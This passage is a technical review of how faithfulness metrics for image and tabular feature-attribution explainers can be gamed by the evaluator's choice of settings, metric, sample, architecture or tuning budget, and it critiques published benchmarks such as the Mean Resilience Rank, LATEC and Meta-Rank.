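On the chest X-rays, an attacker could make any of the three explainers rank first by choosing the settings. Some of these wins were narrow, such as KernelSHAP's 19.55 against 19.95 for gradient saliency. On ImageNet, gradient saliency always ranked first, although settings chosen to favor KernelSHAP cut its lead over KernelSHAP from 3.79 to 0.45. The attack therefore works best when scores are close, and a lead that survives it is stronger evidence than a lead under one setting.

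The printed formula for inter-manipulation doesn't quite match these results. With two rivals, its score rises when a setting worsens all three areas by the same amount, and some of the published choices score lower than the starting settings. All the published choices fit a version that subtracts the rivals' average instead of their sum.

Normalisation shouldn't affect this metric. Standardising a map replaces each attribution score $e_i$ with $(e_i - \mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the map's mean and standard deviation. Since $\sigma$ is positive, this preserves the order of the features and of equal-sized groups of features, so the evaluator removes the same pixels at each step and gets the same curve. The 18 combinations then contain only nine different tests. Normalisation can matter if it also takes absolute values, treats the colour channels separately or clips large scores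 into ties. Otherwise, any difference between the normalised and unnormalised results comes from a new draw of the random noise, and an attacker who keeps the better result is exploiting chance.

### Averaging ranks over the settings

As a defence, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the *Mean Resilience Rank* (MRR). The evaluator ranks the $M$ explainers under every acceptable setting, from 0 for the lowest area to $M-1$ for the highest, and averages the results:

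$$\mathrm{MRR}_m = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{R_m(a)}{M}.$$

An explainer now has to do well across the whole set of settings to come out ahead, so one favorable setting is not enough. Because the average uses ranks, it also removes the effect of step size on the raw areas.

The result still depends on which rules the evaluator includes. With only the noise and blur columns for MNIST, gradient saliency wins with an MRR of 0.17, ahead of LRP at 0.33 and KernelSHAP at 0.50. If the evaluator adds two more strengths of blur that give the same order as the first, LRP wins with 0.17 and gradient saliency has 0.25. An attacker can therefore influence the MRR by filling the set with variants of a favourable rule.

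The ranking also depends on which explainers are compared. Without KernelSHAP, gradient saliency and LRP each win once in the original two-column comparison and tie at 0.25. Gradient saliency led LRP only because KernelSHAP came between them under noise but not under blur. Reporting how often each explainer beats each of the others avoids this problem, since a third explainer can't change the count for any pair.

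Averaged over the four data sets, the published MRR is 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for gradient saliency. But some of the underlying values are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Under the formula, the three explainers' values must add up to one on every data set, yet the total on PneumoniaMNIST is 0.91. On ImageNet, gradient saliency has the worst value, 0.41, even though it came first under the starting settings and all three attacks. If any of the 18 combinations had put a rival first, the attack in favour of that rival should have found it. None did, so gradient saliency should have come first in all 18, which would make its MRR zero. These numbers are therefore weak evidence that LRP is the better explainer, though the idea of averaging over settings doesn't depend on them.

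Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the MRR takes a lot of computation and that deciding which settings are acceptable requires expertise. The MRR also gives every acceptable setting equal weight. If a researcher wants to know what happens when an object's texture disappears but its colours remain, blur is the relevant rule, and averaging in the results for noise makes the answer less useful.

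### Other metrics

Evaluators also change the ranking, usually unintentionally, when they pick a different metric. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) calculated how strongly the scores from different metrics correlate. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024), which extended that study, reports that they found the scores depended heavily on whether the evaluator masked pixels with zeros or random noise, and on whether the evaluator masked the most or least important pixels first.

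Gevaert and colleagues tested more explainers and metrics on eight image data sets and also concluded that the metrics measure different properties. Their definitions show why this is likely:

| Metric | What the evaluator measures | Part of the map tested |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF deletion, up to 15% of pixels | The class score as the top pixels disappear | The top |
| LeRF deletion, up to 15% of pixels | The class score as the bottom pixels disappear | The bottom |
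| Minimal subset deletion | How many top pixels must go before the predicted class changes | The top |
| IROF | The class score as whole segments disappear, most important first | The top regions |
| Sensitivity-n | The correlation between the total attribution of random groups of $n$ features and the drop in score when each group disappears | The whole map |
| Infidelity | The squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict the effect of random changes to the input | The whole map |

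The 15% limit matters because the LeRF and insertion areas are equal only for complete curves. If both tests stop after 15% of the pixels, LeRF deletion covers only nearly intact images and insertion covers only nearly empty ones.

Two of these metrics can therefore disagree even if both are reliable. A map may rank a few decisive pixels correctly and everything else badly, which would give it a good deletion score and a poor Sensitivity-n score. Because of such disagreements, a claim that an explainer is more faithful in general needs support from more than one metric.

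*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) measured this disagreement on a larger scale. Its benchmark, LATEC, covers 17 explainers and 20 metrics, 11 of which test faithfulness. It uses photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape), with three data sets and three model architectures for each type of input.

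For ResNet50, an explainer's rank among the 14 explainers varied across the faithfulness metrics with an average standard deviation of 3.35. Ranks drawn at random from 1 to 14 would have a standard deviation of about 4.0. Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on each explainer's rank significantly more than random ranks would. On images, the faithfulness metrics agreed significantly in all nine combinations of data set and architecture for Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many starting inputs, but in none for occlusion. Averaged over all explainers, they agreed significantly in 44% of the combinations.

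The table shows some of the ranks for images, combined over data sets and architectures. ScoreCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each activation grid by its effect on the class score.

| Explainer | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| ScoreCAM | 9 | 13 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 4 |
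| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 |

Across all 17 explainers, the insertion and deletion ranks correlate at 0.81, so the two rankings are mostly similar here. The deletion and ROAD ranks correlate at −0.18, although both tests remove the most important pixels first. ROAD's smooth fill may explain part of the difference. Grad-CAM and ScoreCAM produce smooth maps, and Song and colleagues found that blurring a map nearly always improved its ROAD score.

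Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting the spread of each explainer's ranks next to their mean. Very different results can have the same mean. Integrated Gradients has a mean faithfulness rank of 7.5 on images, with individual ranks from 1 to 13. An attention-based version of LRP for transformers also has a mean of 7.5, but it came first on three metrics and sixteenth or seventeenth on three others. Someone choosing between them needs to decide which metrics matter for the task.

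### Other images

Even with a fixed metric, an average over images can hide how often the ranking changes between images. Suppose the deletion areas of two explainers differ by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across images. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the explainer that is better on average has the better score on only 54% of images.

How often a study ranks the better explainer first then depends on the sample size. With 100 images, the standard error of the average difference is $0.10/\sqrt{100} = 0.01$, as large as the difference, and about one study in six would put the wrong explainer first. With 1,000 images, fewer than one in a thousand would. Wickstrøm and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs to limit computing time, and Gevaert and colleagues used 256 correctly classified images per data set. Samples of this size can be enough to detect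 large differences but not small ones.

Evaluators should calculate the standard error from the difference between the two explainers on each image, since both tend to have high areas on the same images. Gevaert and colleagues use such a paired test to check which explainers beat a random baseline. A larger sample gives a more precise average, but it doesn't help someone explaining a single prediction. In the example, the explainer with the better average would still be the wrong choice for 46% of images.

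### Other architectures and data sets

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, asked whether a ranking holds for other models and data sets. They evaluated eight explainers, most of them gradient-based, on six convolutional networks and four data sets (satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet). Using both removal orders, they had 26 test cases. In each case they ranked the explainers by the area under the network's accuracy curve.

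They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and called a correlation above 0.8 strong:

| What changed | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture | 18 | 2 |
| The data set | 18 | 5 |
| The removal order (MoRF or LeRF) | 9 | 0 |

For example, guided backpropagation did very well with MoRF removal when the VGG-19 network classified ImageNet photographs, but came third from last when the same architecture classified food. Duan and colleagues switched to ROAD for four of the cases and again found no strong correlations. Rong and colleagues had reported better agreement between MoRF and LeRF with ROAD, but they tested fewer types of model and data.

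Two rankings can have a correlation below 0.8 and still have much in common. If one of eight explainers drops from first place to fifth and the four below it each move up one place, the correlation is 0.76. The result shows that the exact order seldom carries over, but not whether one case is enough to recognise a consistently bad explainer.

The rankings were much more stable within a single training run. When Duan and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images after 50, 100, 150 and 200 rounds of training, the rankings hardly changed. This makes it less likely that randomness in the test caused the large differences between architectures. It also suggests developers can keep the same explainer while they continue to train a model, but should check again if they change the architecture.

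To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues calculate a *Meta-Rank* score for each explainer. For each pair of explainers $p$ and $q$, they count the share of cases $P$ in which $p$ ranks higher, and look for scores $\kappa$ such that

$$\kappa_p - \kappa_q = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If $p$ wins 20 of the 26 cases, its score should be $\log(20/6) = 1.20$ higher. Eight explainers form 28 pairs, so their eight scores usually can't satisfy all 28 equations exactly. The difference is infinite if one explainer wins every case, which an evaluator would have to handle separately.

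Gradient times input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. Deconvolution, an older gradient method, came last with −3.97. The gap between the top two corresponds to the first beating the second in about 56% of cases, which is little reason to prefer it. The ranking also depends on the mix of cases. Ten of the 26 use satellite images, because Duan and colleagues trained five networks on that data set and used only two or three on each of the others.

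LATEC seems to contradict these results. Klein and colleagues report that rankings generally carry over between data sets and architectures for the same type of input, with exceptions for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. Differences between the two benchmarks could explain this. LATEC uses many metrics, which can average out some of the variation in any one of them. Its image comparison also includes explainers, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, that do badly on almost every faithfulness metric. Including them makes rankings look more alike, even if the order of the leading methods changes. Gevaert and colleagues agree with Duan and colleagues about data sets, and advise evaluators to run the metrics again for each new use.

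All three benchmarks give reasons not to assume that a ranking holds for a very different kind of data. In LATEC, LIME had a mean faithfulness rank of 14.7 out of 17 on images but 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, the best mean of any method there. Klein and colleagues link its poor results on images and medical scans to the difficulty of dividing large inputs into suitable regions.

### The size of the attribution scores

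Repeating a test with other settings, images or models can't reveal errors that the metric can't detect in any of them. Insertion and deletion curves, for example, depend only on the order of the attribution scores, so they miss any error that changes the scores' sizes but not their order.

Consider two maps of the earlier review, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb":

| Word | Map 1 | Map 2 | Actual drop when the word disappears |
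|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| the | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| thin | −0.30 | −0.01 | −0.30 |

Both maps rank the words in the same order, so their insertion and deletion curves are identical. But Map 2 wrongly gives "the" almost as much credit as "superb" and hides the negative effect of "thin". Sensitivity-n with $n = 1$ can distinguish the maps because it compares the scores with the actual drops. The correlation is 1.00 for Map 1 and 0.80 for Map 2. The magnitude-aligned metric presented at IJCAI 2024 accounts for both the size and the order of the scores.

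How much this matters depends on how people use the map. If a program only selects the ten highest-ranked words, only the order matters. If a person looks at a coloured overlay, the strength of each colour is also part of the explanation, and an evaluation by rank alone does not test it.

### Areas from different models

Comparing areas between models causes a different problem, because the attainable limits differ. In the four-feature example, the AOPC limits were 0.36 and 0.64. A second model might give each of the four features the same weight:

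$$0.1 + 0.225\,(a + b + c + d).$$

The second model's score also runs from 0.1 to 1.0, but every order has an AOPC of 0.45, so that is the best result any explainer can get. On the first model, 0.45 would be a poor result, less than a third of the way from the worst order to the best. If a researcher reported 0.45 for one model and 0.58 for the other, readers couldn't tell from the gap how well the explainer worked on each.

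The normalised score from *Normalized AOPC* rescales each value between the model's limits:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{worst}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{best}} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{worst}}}.$$

For the first model, ranking A gets 1.00 and ranking B gets 0.79. For the second model, the formula divides zero by zero, which is reasonable because no order is better than any other.

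The limits also differ between inputs to the same model, so normalising each input separately can change which explainer has the better average. Suppose the possible AOPC values run from 0.40 to 0.50 on one image and from 0.10 to 0.80 on another. Explainer P scores 0.50 and 0.45, and explainer Q scores 0.42 and 0.55. Q has the higher raw average, 0.485 against 0.475. After normalisation, P has the higher average, 0.75 against 0.42, because its order on the first image was the best possible. Raw averages give more weight to images on which the order makes a large difference to the score, while normalised averages weight every image equally, including those on which the order hardly matters.

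Meta-Rank and LATEC convert scores to ranks or standardise them to avoid comparing raw areas directly between models. A drawback of ranks is that a negligible lead counts as much as a large one.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

A proposal from September 2026 replaces removal with prediction. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, it should be possible to reproduce the model's outputs from the explanation alone. Their test is for tabular data and works as follows for SHAP (Shapley-value attributions) or LIME:

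1. Compute the attributions for a set of training rows.
2. For each column, sort the rows by their value in that column, divide them into 20 groups and average the column's attributions within each group. Joining the averages gives a curve that shows the column's typical effect at each value.
3. For a new row, read off the effect of each column from its curve, add the effects together and add a constant.
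4. Compare the results with the model's actual outputs on rows that the explainer has not used, and report $R^2$, the share of the variation in those outputs that the rebuilt predictor reproduces.

In step 3, only the constant is fitted to the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer want to avoid a flexible predictor because it could learn patterns missing from the explanation and make the explanation appear to contain them.

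Unlike an insertion curve, this test is sensitive to the size of the scores. If a model is additive and an explainer reports exactly half of every feature's effect, the features are in the right order and both curves are perfect. Sensitivity-n doesn't detect the error either, because halving every score leaves a correlation unchanged. But the rebuilt predictor reproduces only half of each deviation from the average, so its $R^2$ is 0.75.

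The study used 13 real data sets, 9 synthetic designs and four types of model. It also tested partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction when one column is set to each value in turn. Selbæk and Hammer prove that the sum of these curves is the best possible additive approximation of the model if the columns are independent. Consistent with the proof, on independent columns SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence, but it scored highest on real data with dependent columns.

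The test evaluates a summary over many rows, so explanations that are correct for each row can fail it. Suppose a model's output is $x_1 x_2$, and the two features are independent with mean zero. In each row, both features have a Shapley value of $x_1x_2/2$, and the two values add up to the output. But at any fixed value of either feature, its attributions average to zero, so both curves are flat and the rebuilt predictor has an $R^2$ of zero. The method also needs each feature to mean the same thing in every row, which is true of a column for house size but not of the top left pixel in a photograph.

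### Testing the metric with damaged explanations

Selbæk and Hammer's controls are useful beyond their own metric. They damage an explanation on purpose and check whether the metric gives it a worse score:

- *Permuted curves* keep the same effect sizes but assign them to the wrong feature values.
- *Randomised curves* replace the effects with random numbers that have a similar spread.
- *Corrupted curves* add noise in stages, from a tenth of the curve's own standard deviation to four times as much.

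The two forms of complete destruction are null controls, because they leave almost no correct information. The graded corruption tests whether a metric can also detect smaller errors. Of the established metrics that Selbæk and Hammer tested, infidelity did not penalise a permuted explanation, while complexity and sparseness scored the damaged explanation better than the intact one. The result for infidelity is more serious, since it is meant to measure faithfulness. Complexity and sparseness measure how concentrated the scores are, so they can work as designed and still give a wrong explanation the better score.

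A null control is necessary because a test can produce a high $R^2$ without measuring anything about the attributions of individual features. The paper warns against one such test, which adds up the SHAP values of each training row and predicts a new row from the sums of its neighbours. SHAP values always add up to the model's output minus its average output, so the prediction depends only on the model's outputs. Invented attributions with the same totals would get exactly the same score.

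A simple null control for insertion and deletion curves is to shuffle the attribution scores among the pixels, which should give the same areas as a random order. Adding progressively more noise to the scores should make both areas worse on average. But shuffling also scatters the top pixels, and Song and colleagues showed that scattered holes do less damage than a single block of the same size. A harder control is the same explainer's map for a different image, because it keeps the explainer's usual smoothness and its tendency to highlight the centre. If that map scores almost as well as the correct one, most of the score comes from the typical shape and position of the highlighted regions.

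## How much an explainer's settings change its maps and its score

Most of the benchmarks described so far tested each explainer with only one set of settings. Different settings might have moved an explainer up or down the ranking. Some explainers have almost nothing to adjust, while others have thousands of possible configurations.

### Changing one setting at a time

In *SAM* (2020), Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen changed one explainer setting at a time and kept the others at their defaults. They explained the predictions of GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and a specially trained version of each on 1,735 ImageNet images. For every image, they compared the resulting maps with three measures, each of which equals 1 when the maps are identical. Spearman correlation compares the ranking of the pixels, a second measure compares the directions of the edges, and the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares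 local patterns of brightness and contrast.

They also computed the insertion and deletion areas of every map. The table gives the results for the standard ResNet50. The number after each ± is the standard deviation across settings, computed for each image and then averaged over all images. The explainer Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest region it can blur to remove the model's confidence in a class.

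| Explainer and setting varied | SSIM | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, 50 to 800 noisy copies | 0.79 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
| Occlusion, patches 52 to 54 pixels wide | 0.96 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 |
| Occlusion, patches 5 to 53 pixels wide | 0.82 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 |
| LIME, five random seeds | 0.56 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |
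| Meaningful Perturbation, five random seeds | 0.72 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |

Changing the random seed, which only determines the random numbers the explainer draws, altered LIME's maps more than any other change in the table, but the insertion area changed much less. Changing the patch size left the maps fairly similar but produced by far the largest spread in insertion area. How different two maps look is therefore a poor indicator of how much their scores differ.

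The best patch size can also differ between insertion and deletion. Patches of about 53 pixels had a better insertion area than the average over all five sizes (0.596 against 0.485), but a worse deletion area (0.258 against 0.234). GoogLeNet showed the same pattern, as did the grid search in *Making Sense of Dependence*, where finer patches improved deletion and worsened insertion.

No patch size suits every image. Bansal and colleagues placed a tennis ball on an empty 224 × 224 background at two sizes, 19 and 84 pixels wide. For the large ball, patches of up to 29 pixels produced blank maps, because covering a small part of the ball barely changed the prediction. For the small ball, large patches produced a highlighted area bigger than the ball. Someone choosing a patch size usually doesn't know how large the decisive object will be.

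Schlegel and Hänsch found a similar trade-off in their radar images of floods. Large patches changed the prediction more, but they often covered both water and land, so it was impossible to tell from the score which had mattered. Small patches separated water from land but took more computation, since covering a 512 × 512 image without overlap takes 4,096 patches of 8 × 8 pixels but only 16 of 128 × 128. Superpixels that followed the shoreline mixed water and land less than squares did.

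### Changes that average out and changes that don't

A setting can change the score of every image and still have little effect on the average. If a new seed raises LIME's insertion area on some images and lowers it on others, the changes mostly cancel. If the changes are independent across 1,735 images and have a standard deviation of 0.042 per image, the standard deviation of the average would be $0.042/\sqrt{1735} \approx 0.001$.

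Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over all images, then calculated the spread of those averages across settings. For LIME's insertion area, changing the number of superpixels caused 130.5 times as much spread as changing the seed. For Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of optimisation steps caused 74 times as much spread as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius caused 16.6 times as much. The exact ratios are uncertain because the denominator is a very small spread estimated from five seeds, but the difference is large.

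Changing the seed therefore can do little to improve a benchmark average, while changing the number of superpixels can improve it a lot. The seed can still change the map for a single prediction, so a doctor who runs LIME twice on the same scan may get two different maps, even if the average score in a published comparison hardly changed.

A small spread also doesn't mean the scores are good. SmoothGrad's insertion area varied little, but its insertion area minus its deletion area was −0.03. A random order would average zero on this difference if both tests used the same fill, and Bansal and colleagues describe both as using zeros. No setting in the range they tried is likely to produce a strong result.

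### Classifiers that resist small changes

The specially trained classifiers are *robust*, meaning that their training included images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. On the robust ResNet50, SmoothGrad's maps were almost identical for every number of copies, with an SSIM of 0.98. The spread in insertion area fell from 0.039 to 0.009 for SmoothGrad and from 0.056 to 0.023 for Meaningful Perturbation.

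Robust training did not help LIME, whose spread stayed at 0.042. When occlusion patches ranged from 5 to 53 pixels, the maps for the robust ResNet50 were less alike than those for the standard one, with an SSIM of 0.69 compared with 0.82. Bansal and colleagues suggest that robust training makes a model resistant to changes in individual pixels but not to the removal of whole regions.

Switching to a robust classifier gives stable maps but lowers accuracy. The robust ResNet50 classified 56.25% of ImageNet validation images correctly, compared with 75.59% for the standard one. Its maps also explain its own predictions, not those of the standard model.

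Bansal and colleagues also found a reason to distrust smoothing when they tested the robust classifiers. As they averaged gradients over more noisy copies of the image, SmoothGrad's maps for the standard ResNet50 grew more similar to the plain gradients of the robust one, with SSIM rising to as much as 1.4 times its starting value. They warn that a user could conclude that the two networks work alike. The warning is reasonable, but the similarity may only mean that both maps are smooth, and it doesn't show that smoothing made the maps less faithful.

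### The gamma rule

LRP has many more settings, because each layer can have its own propagation rule. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, studied one family of rules that a single constant, $\gamma$, controls. The rule divides the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron $k$ among the neurons $j$ in the layer below:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\,R_k.$$

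Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight connecting it to neuron $k$, and $w_{jk}^+$ equals the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. A larger $\gamma$ emphasizes positive contributions more. At $\gamma = 0$, positive and negative contributions count equally, as in the epsilon rule. As $\gamma$ grows towards infinity, the negative contributions disappear, which gives the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$.

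A small example shows how this can change a removal order. Suppose a neuron receives a contribution of 3 from feature $p$ and −1 from feature $q$, and has a relevance of 2 to pass down. A second neuron has a relevance of 2.5 and receives input only from $q$. The features then get these scores:

| $\gamma$ | Score of $p$ | Score of $q$ | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.50 | $p$ |
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.10 | $p$ |
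| 10 | 2.06 | 2.44 | $q$ |
| Infinity | 2.00 | 2.50 | $q$ |

The scores add up to 4.5 in every row, but their order changes between $\gamma = 1$ and $\gamma = 10$. If the model's output is the sum of the two neurons, and neither can go below zero, removing $p$ lowers the output from 4.5 to 2.5, while removing $q$ lowers it only to 3. The smaller values of $\gamma$ therefore give the better deletion curve in this example. In a real network, relevance passes through many layers, so the best value of $\gamma$ is much harder to predict.

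### A search over 2,592 configurations

Pahde and colleagues tested the rule on VGG-13, a network with ten convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They divided the layers into four groups: the first three convolutional layers, the next four, the last three, and the fully connected layers. Each group could have a $\gamma$ of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 10.

They ran every combination with and without *canonization*, which rewrites a network without changing the function it computes. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. If a layer computes $wx + b$ and the next one multiplies the result by $s$ and adds $t$, a single layer with weight $sw$ and constant $sb + t$ does the same job. The predictions don't change, but LRP divides relevance layer by layer, so the map can. The total number of configurations was

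$$2 \times 6^4 = 2592.$$

For each one, they measured five properties of the maps:

- faithfulness, as the area over the deletion curve (AOPC) with blurred regions
- localisation, or how much of the relevance falls on the labelled object
- complexity, or how concentrated the scores are
- robustness, or how little the map changes when the input changes slightly
- randomisation, or how much the map changes when LRP explains a different class

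Each metric favoured a different configuration. Robustness depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the first three layers, and randomisation mostly on $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers. For faithfulness, the best $\gamma$ for the early layers depended strongly on canonization. However, a high $\gamma$ in the early layers appeared to help faithfulness, localisation and complexity alike, probably by making the maps less noisy.

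The best settings for LRP can therefore be defined only for a given metric. For faithfulness, the replacement rule must also be specified, because it can change which of two maps scores higher. Pahde and colleagues used only blur as the replacement.

Their curves show the average score for each value of $\gamma$ in one group, taken over all 216 combinations of values in the other three. This shows which groups matter on average, but it can hide interactions between groups, so a value that does well on average may not belong to the best combination. They searched exhaustively to show how much the settings matter, and suggest random or evolutionary search for practical use. EVO-LRP later used evolutionary search.

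### The same explainer name with different parts

Explainers that only use the model's outputs also have many settings, and comparisons often fail to separate the effects of these settings from those of the method itself. These explainers divide the image into segments, choose which segments to cover in each sample, run the model on the covered images, and calculate attribution scores from the outputs. Papers usually present these steps together, so readers can't tell which step is responsible for the explainer's performance. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) separated the steps of such explainers and recombined them.

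They tested more than 300 combinations on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet50), which took nearly a billion model runs. They scored each combination by its symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the LeRF area minus the MoRF area, and used the image's mean colour as the fill. The next table shows average SRG in percent when each sample covered random segments. PDA (prediction difference analysis) scores a segment by the average drop in output when it is covered.

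| Samples per image | PDA | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
| 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |

RISE scores more than twice as high as LIME with 50 samples, but LIME is ahead with 400. The number of segments probably explains LIME's low score with 50 samples. Each image had about 49 segments, so LIME's linear model had to estimate about 50 unknowns from 50 samples. It could fit every output exactly, including the noise, whereas RISE only takes averages. Comparing the methods with 50 samples each would look fair but would mostly show that LIME needs more samples.

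The choice of samples also made a large difference. Pihlgren and Främling compared random samples with an imitation of KernelSHAP's default approach, which starts with samples that cover almost no segments or almost all of them. At the largest sample size, random samples raised LIME's score from 18.2 to 25.8 and SHAP's from 18.8 to 24.0. The SHAP scores may not apply to the standard software, because their formula as printed isn't the weighted regression that KernelSHAP solves. It multiplies the inputs and outputs by the sample's weight but leaves out the constant term.

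Segmentation had a smaller but consistent effect, as did the way of turning segment scores into pixel scores. The usual approach gives every pixel in a segment the same score. RISE instead uses masks with soft edges, and Pihlgren and Främling extended this to the other methods by giving pixel $p$ the weighted average

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s M_s^p}{\sum_s M_s^p},$$

where $w_s$ is the score of segment $s$ and $M_s^p$ is how strongly that segment's mask covers the pixel. Switching from square segments with uniform scores to superpixels with soft edges raised LIME from 14.9 to 18.2 and RISE from 15.9 to 18.8, averaged over all sampling schemes. Under either arrangement, the best and worst of PDA, LIME, SHAP and RISE were at most 1.4 points apart.

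The experiment supports the paper's conclusion that the choice of named method matters less than the parts around it, at least for these four methods and this metric. It doesn't show how much of the gain from soft edges comes from better attributions. Uniform scores leave all the pixels in a segment tied, and the evaluation broke those ties in an arbitrary order, whereas soft edges rank the centre of a segment ahead of its border. The paper's version of RISE also omits the original's random shifting of masks.

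Comparisons between explainers, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, also often use maps computed at different network layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that diverse methods performed similarly when compared at the same layer. It measured localisation, so the result may not hold for insertion and deletion curves.

### Why some explainers have more to tune

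Plain gradient saliency has almost nothing to tune beyond how to merge the colour channels. For SmoothGrad, trying three noise levels with five numbers of copies gives 15 configurations. For LRP, trying six values of $\gamma$ for each of four groups of layers gives 1,296, not counting canonization. If Pahde and colleagues had set $\gamma$ separately for each of VGG-13's 13 layers, they would have had $6^{13}$ combinations, or about 13 billion.

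How much a search could gain depends on both the number of configurations and how much the score varies among them. Many of LRP's configurations may produce nearly the same map, whereas five patch sizes were enough to change occlusion's insertion area considerably.

Some configurations also take much more computation to test than others. Insertion and deletion curves of 100 steps each need about 200 model runs per image. An LRP map adds the equivalent of only a few runs, but a RISE map with 8,000 masks adds 8,000. With the same computation, a researcher could try about 40 LRP configurations for every new set of RISE masks. Reusing outputs narrows the gap, because the first 4,000 masks of an 8,000-mask run also give the 4,000-mask map.

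### The case for tuning

Developers often chose an explainer's default settings on models that its users no longer run, or on images unlike the users' own. Pahde and colleagues compared two ready-made groups of LRP rules on four networks. Both groups use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers, but one sets $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and the other sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. The table shows their AOPC (higher is better) on ImageNet photographs.

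| Network | $\alpha = 2$, original network | $\alpha = 2$, canonized | $\alpha = 1$, original network | $\alpha = 1$, canonized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

On VGG-16 and ResNet-18, the settings hardly matter. Canonization improves both groups of rules on DenseNet-121, but on EfficientNet-B0 it lowers one group's score from 0.29 to 0.20. Someone who carried over the $\alpha = 2$ rules and canonization from VGG-16, where they work well, would get much worse maps on EfficientNet-B0. A small test on the new network would reveal the problem.

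Someone who needs to explain a particular model wants the best map they can get, so they have little reason to keep poor default settings. Leaving every explainer at its defaults doesn't make a comparison neutral, because the defaults reflect how much effort each developer put into choosing them. An explainer with well-chosen defaults can score higher than a better one whose developer never adjusted it.

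Results at the default settings are still useful to people who will run the software without tuning it. Tuned results show how good each explainer can be on a given model. To measure that, a researcher has to tune every explainer and then test the chosen settings on new images, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

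## How searching on the reported metric biases a comparison

If a researcher tries many settings of an explainer and publishes only the best insertion or deletion score, that score can mislead readers for three reasons. The researcher may have tried more settings for this explainer than for its rivals, the best score may be partly due to chance in the choice of images, and the winning settings may improve the score without explaining the model any better. These problems often occur together, but different checks expose them.

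| Problem | Does the gain survive on new images? | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal tuning budgets | Yes | Giving the rivals as many tries |
| Selection bias | Only in part | Scoring the chosen settings on new images |
| Fitting the metric | Yes | Scoring the chosen settings with a different metric |

### Unequal tuning budgets

Take two explainers that are equally good, in the sense that the true scores of their settings follow the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Higher scores are better, as with insertion. A researcher who tries $n$ random settings and keeps the best can expect a score of

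$$0.50 + 0.02\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected value of the highest of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Settings tried | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_n$ | 0 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Expected best score | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.550 | 0.565 |

If the researcher tries 100 settings of one explainer and a single setting of the other, the expected gap is 0.050. The chosen setting would score about 0.550 again on new images, so the gap isn't a measurement error. But it shouldn't be credited to the explainer, because the other explainer would have gained just as much from the same search.

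When two explainers are equally good, the one with the larger search budget usually wins. An explainer tuned over 100 hyperparameter settings beats an equally good one tuned over 10 in 91% of comparisons, because each of the 110 settings is equally likely to score best and 100 of them belong to the first explainer. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution.

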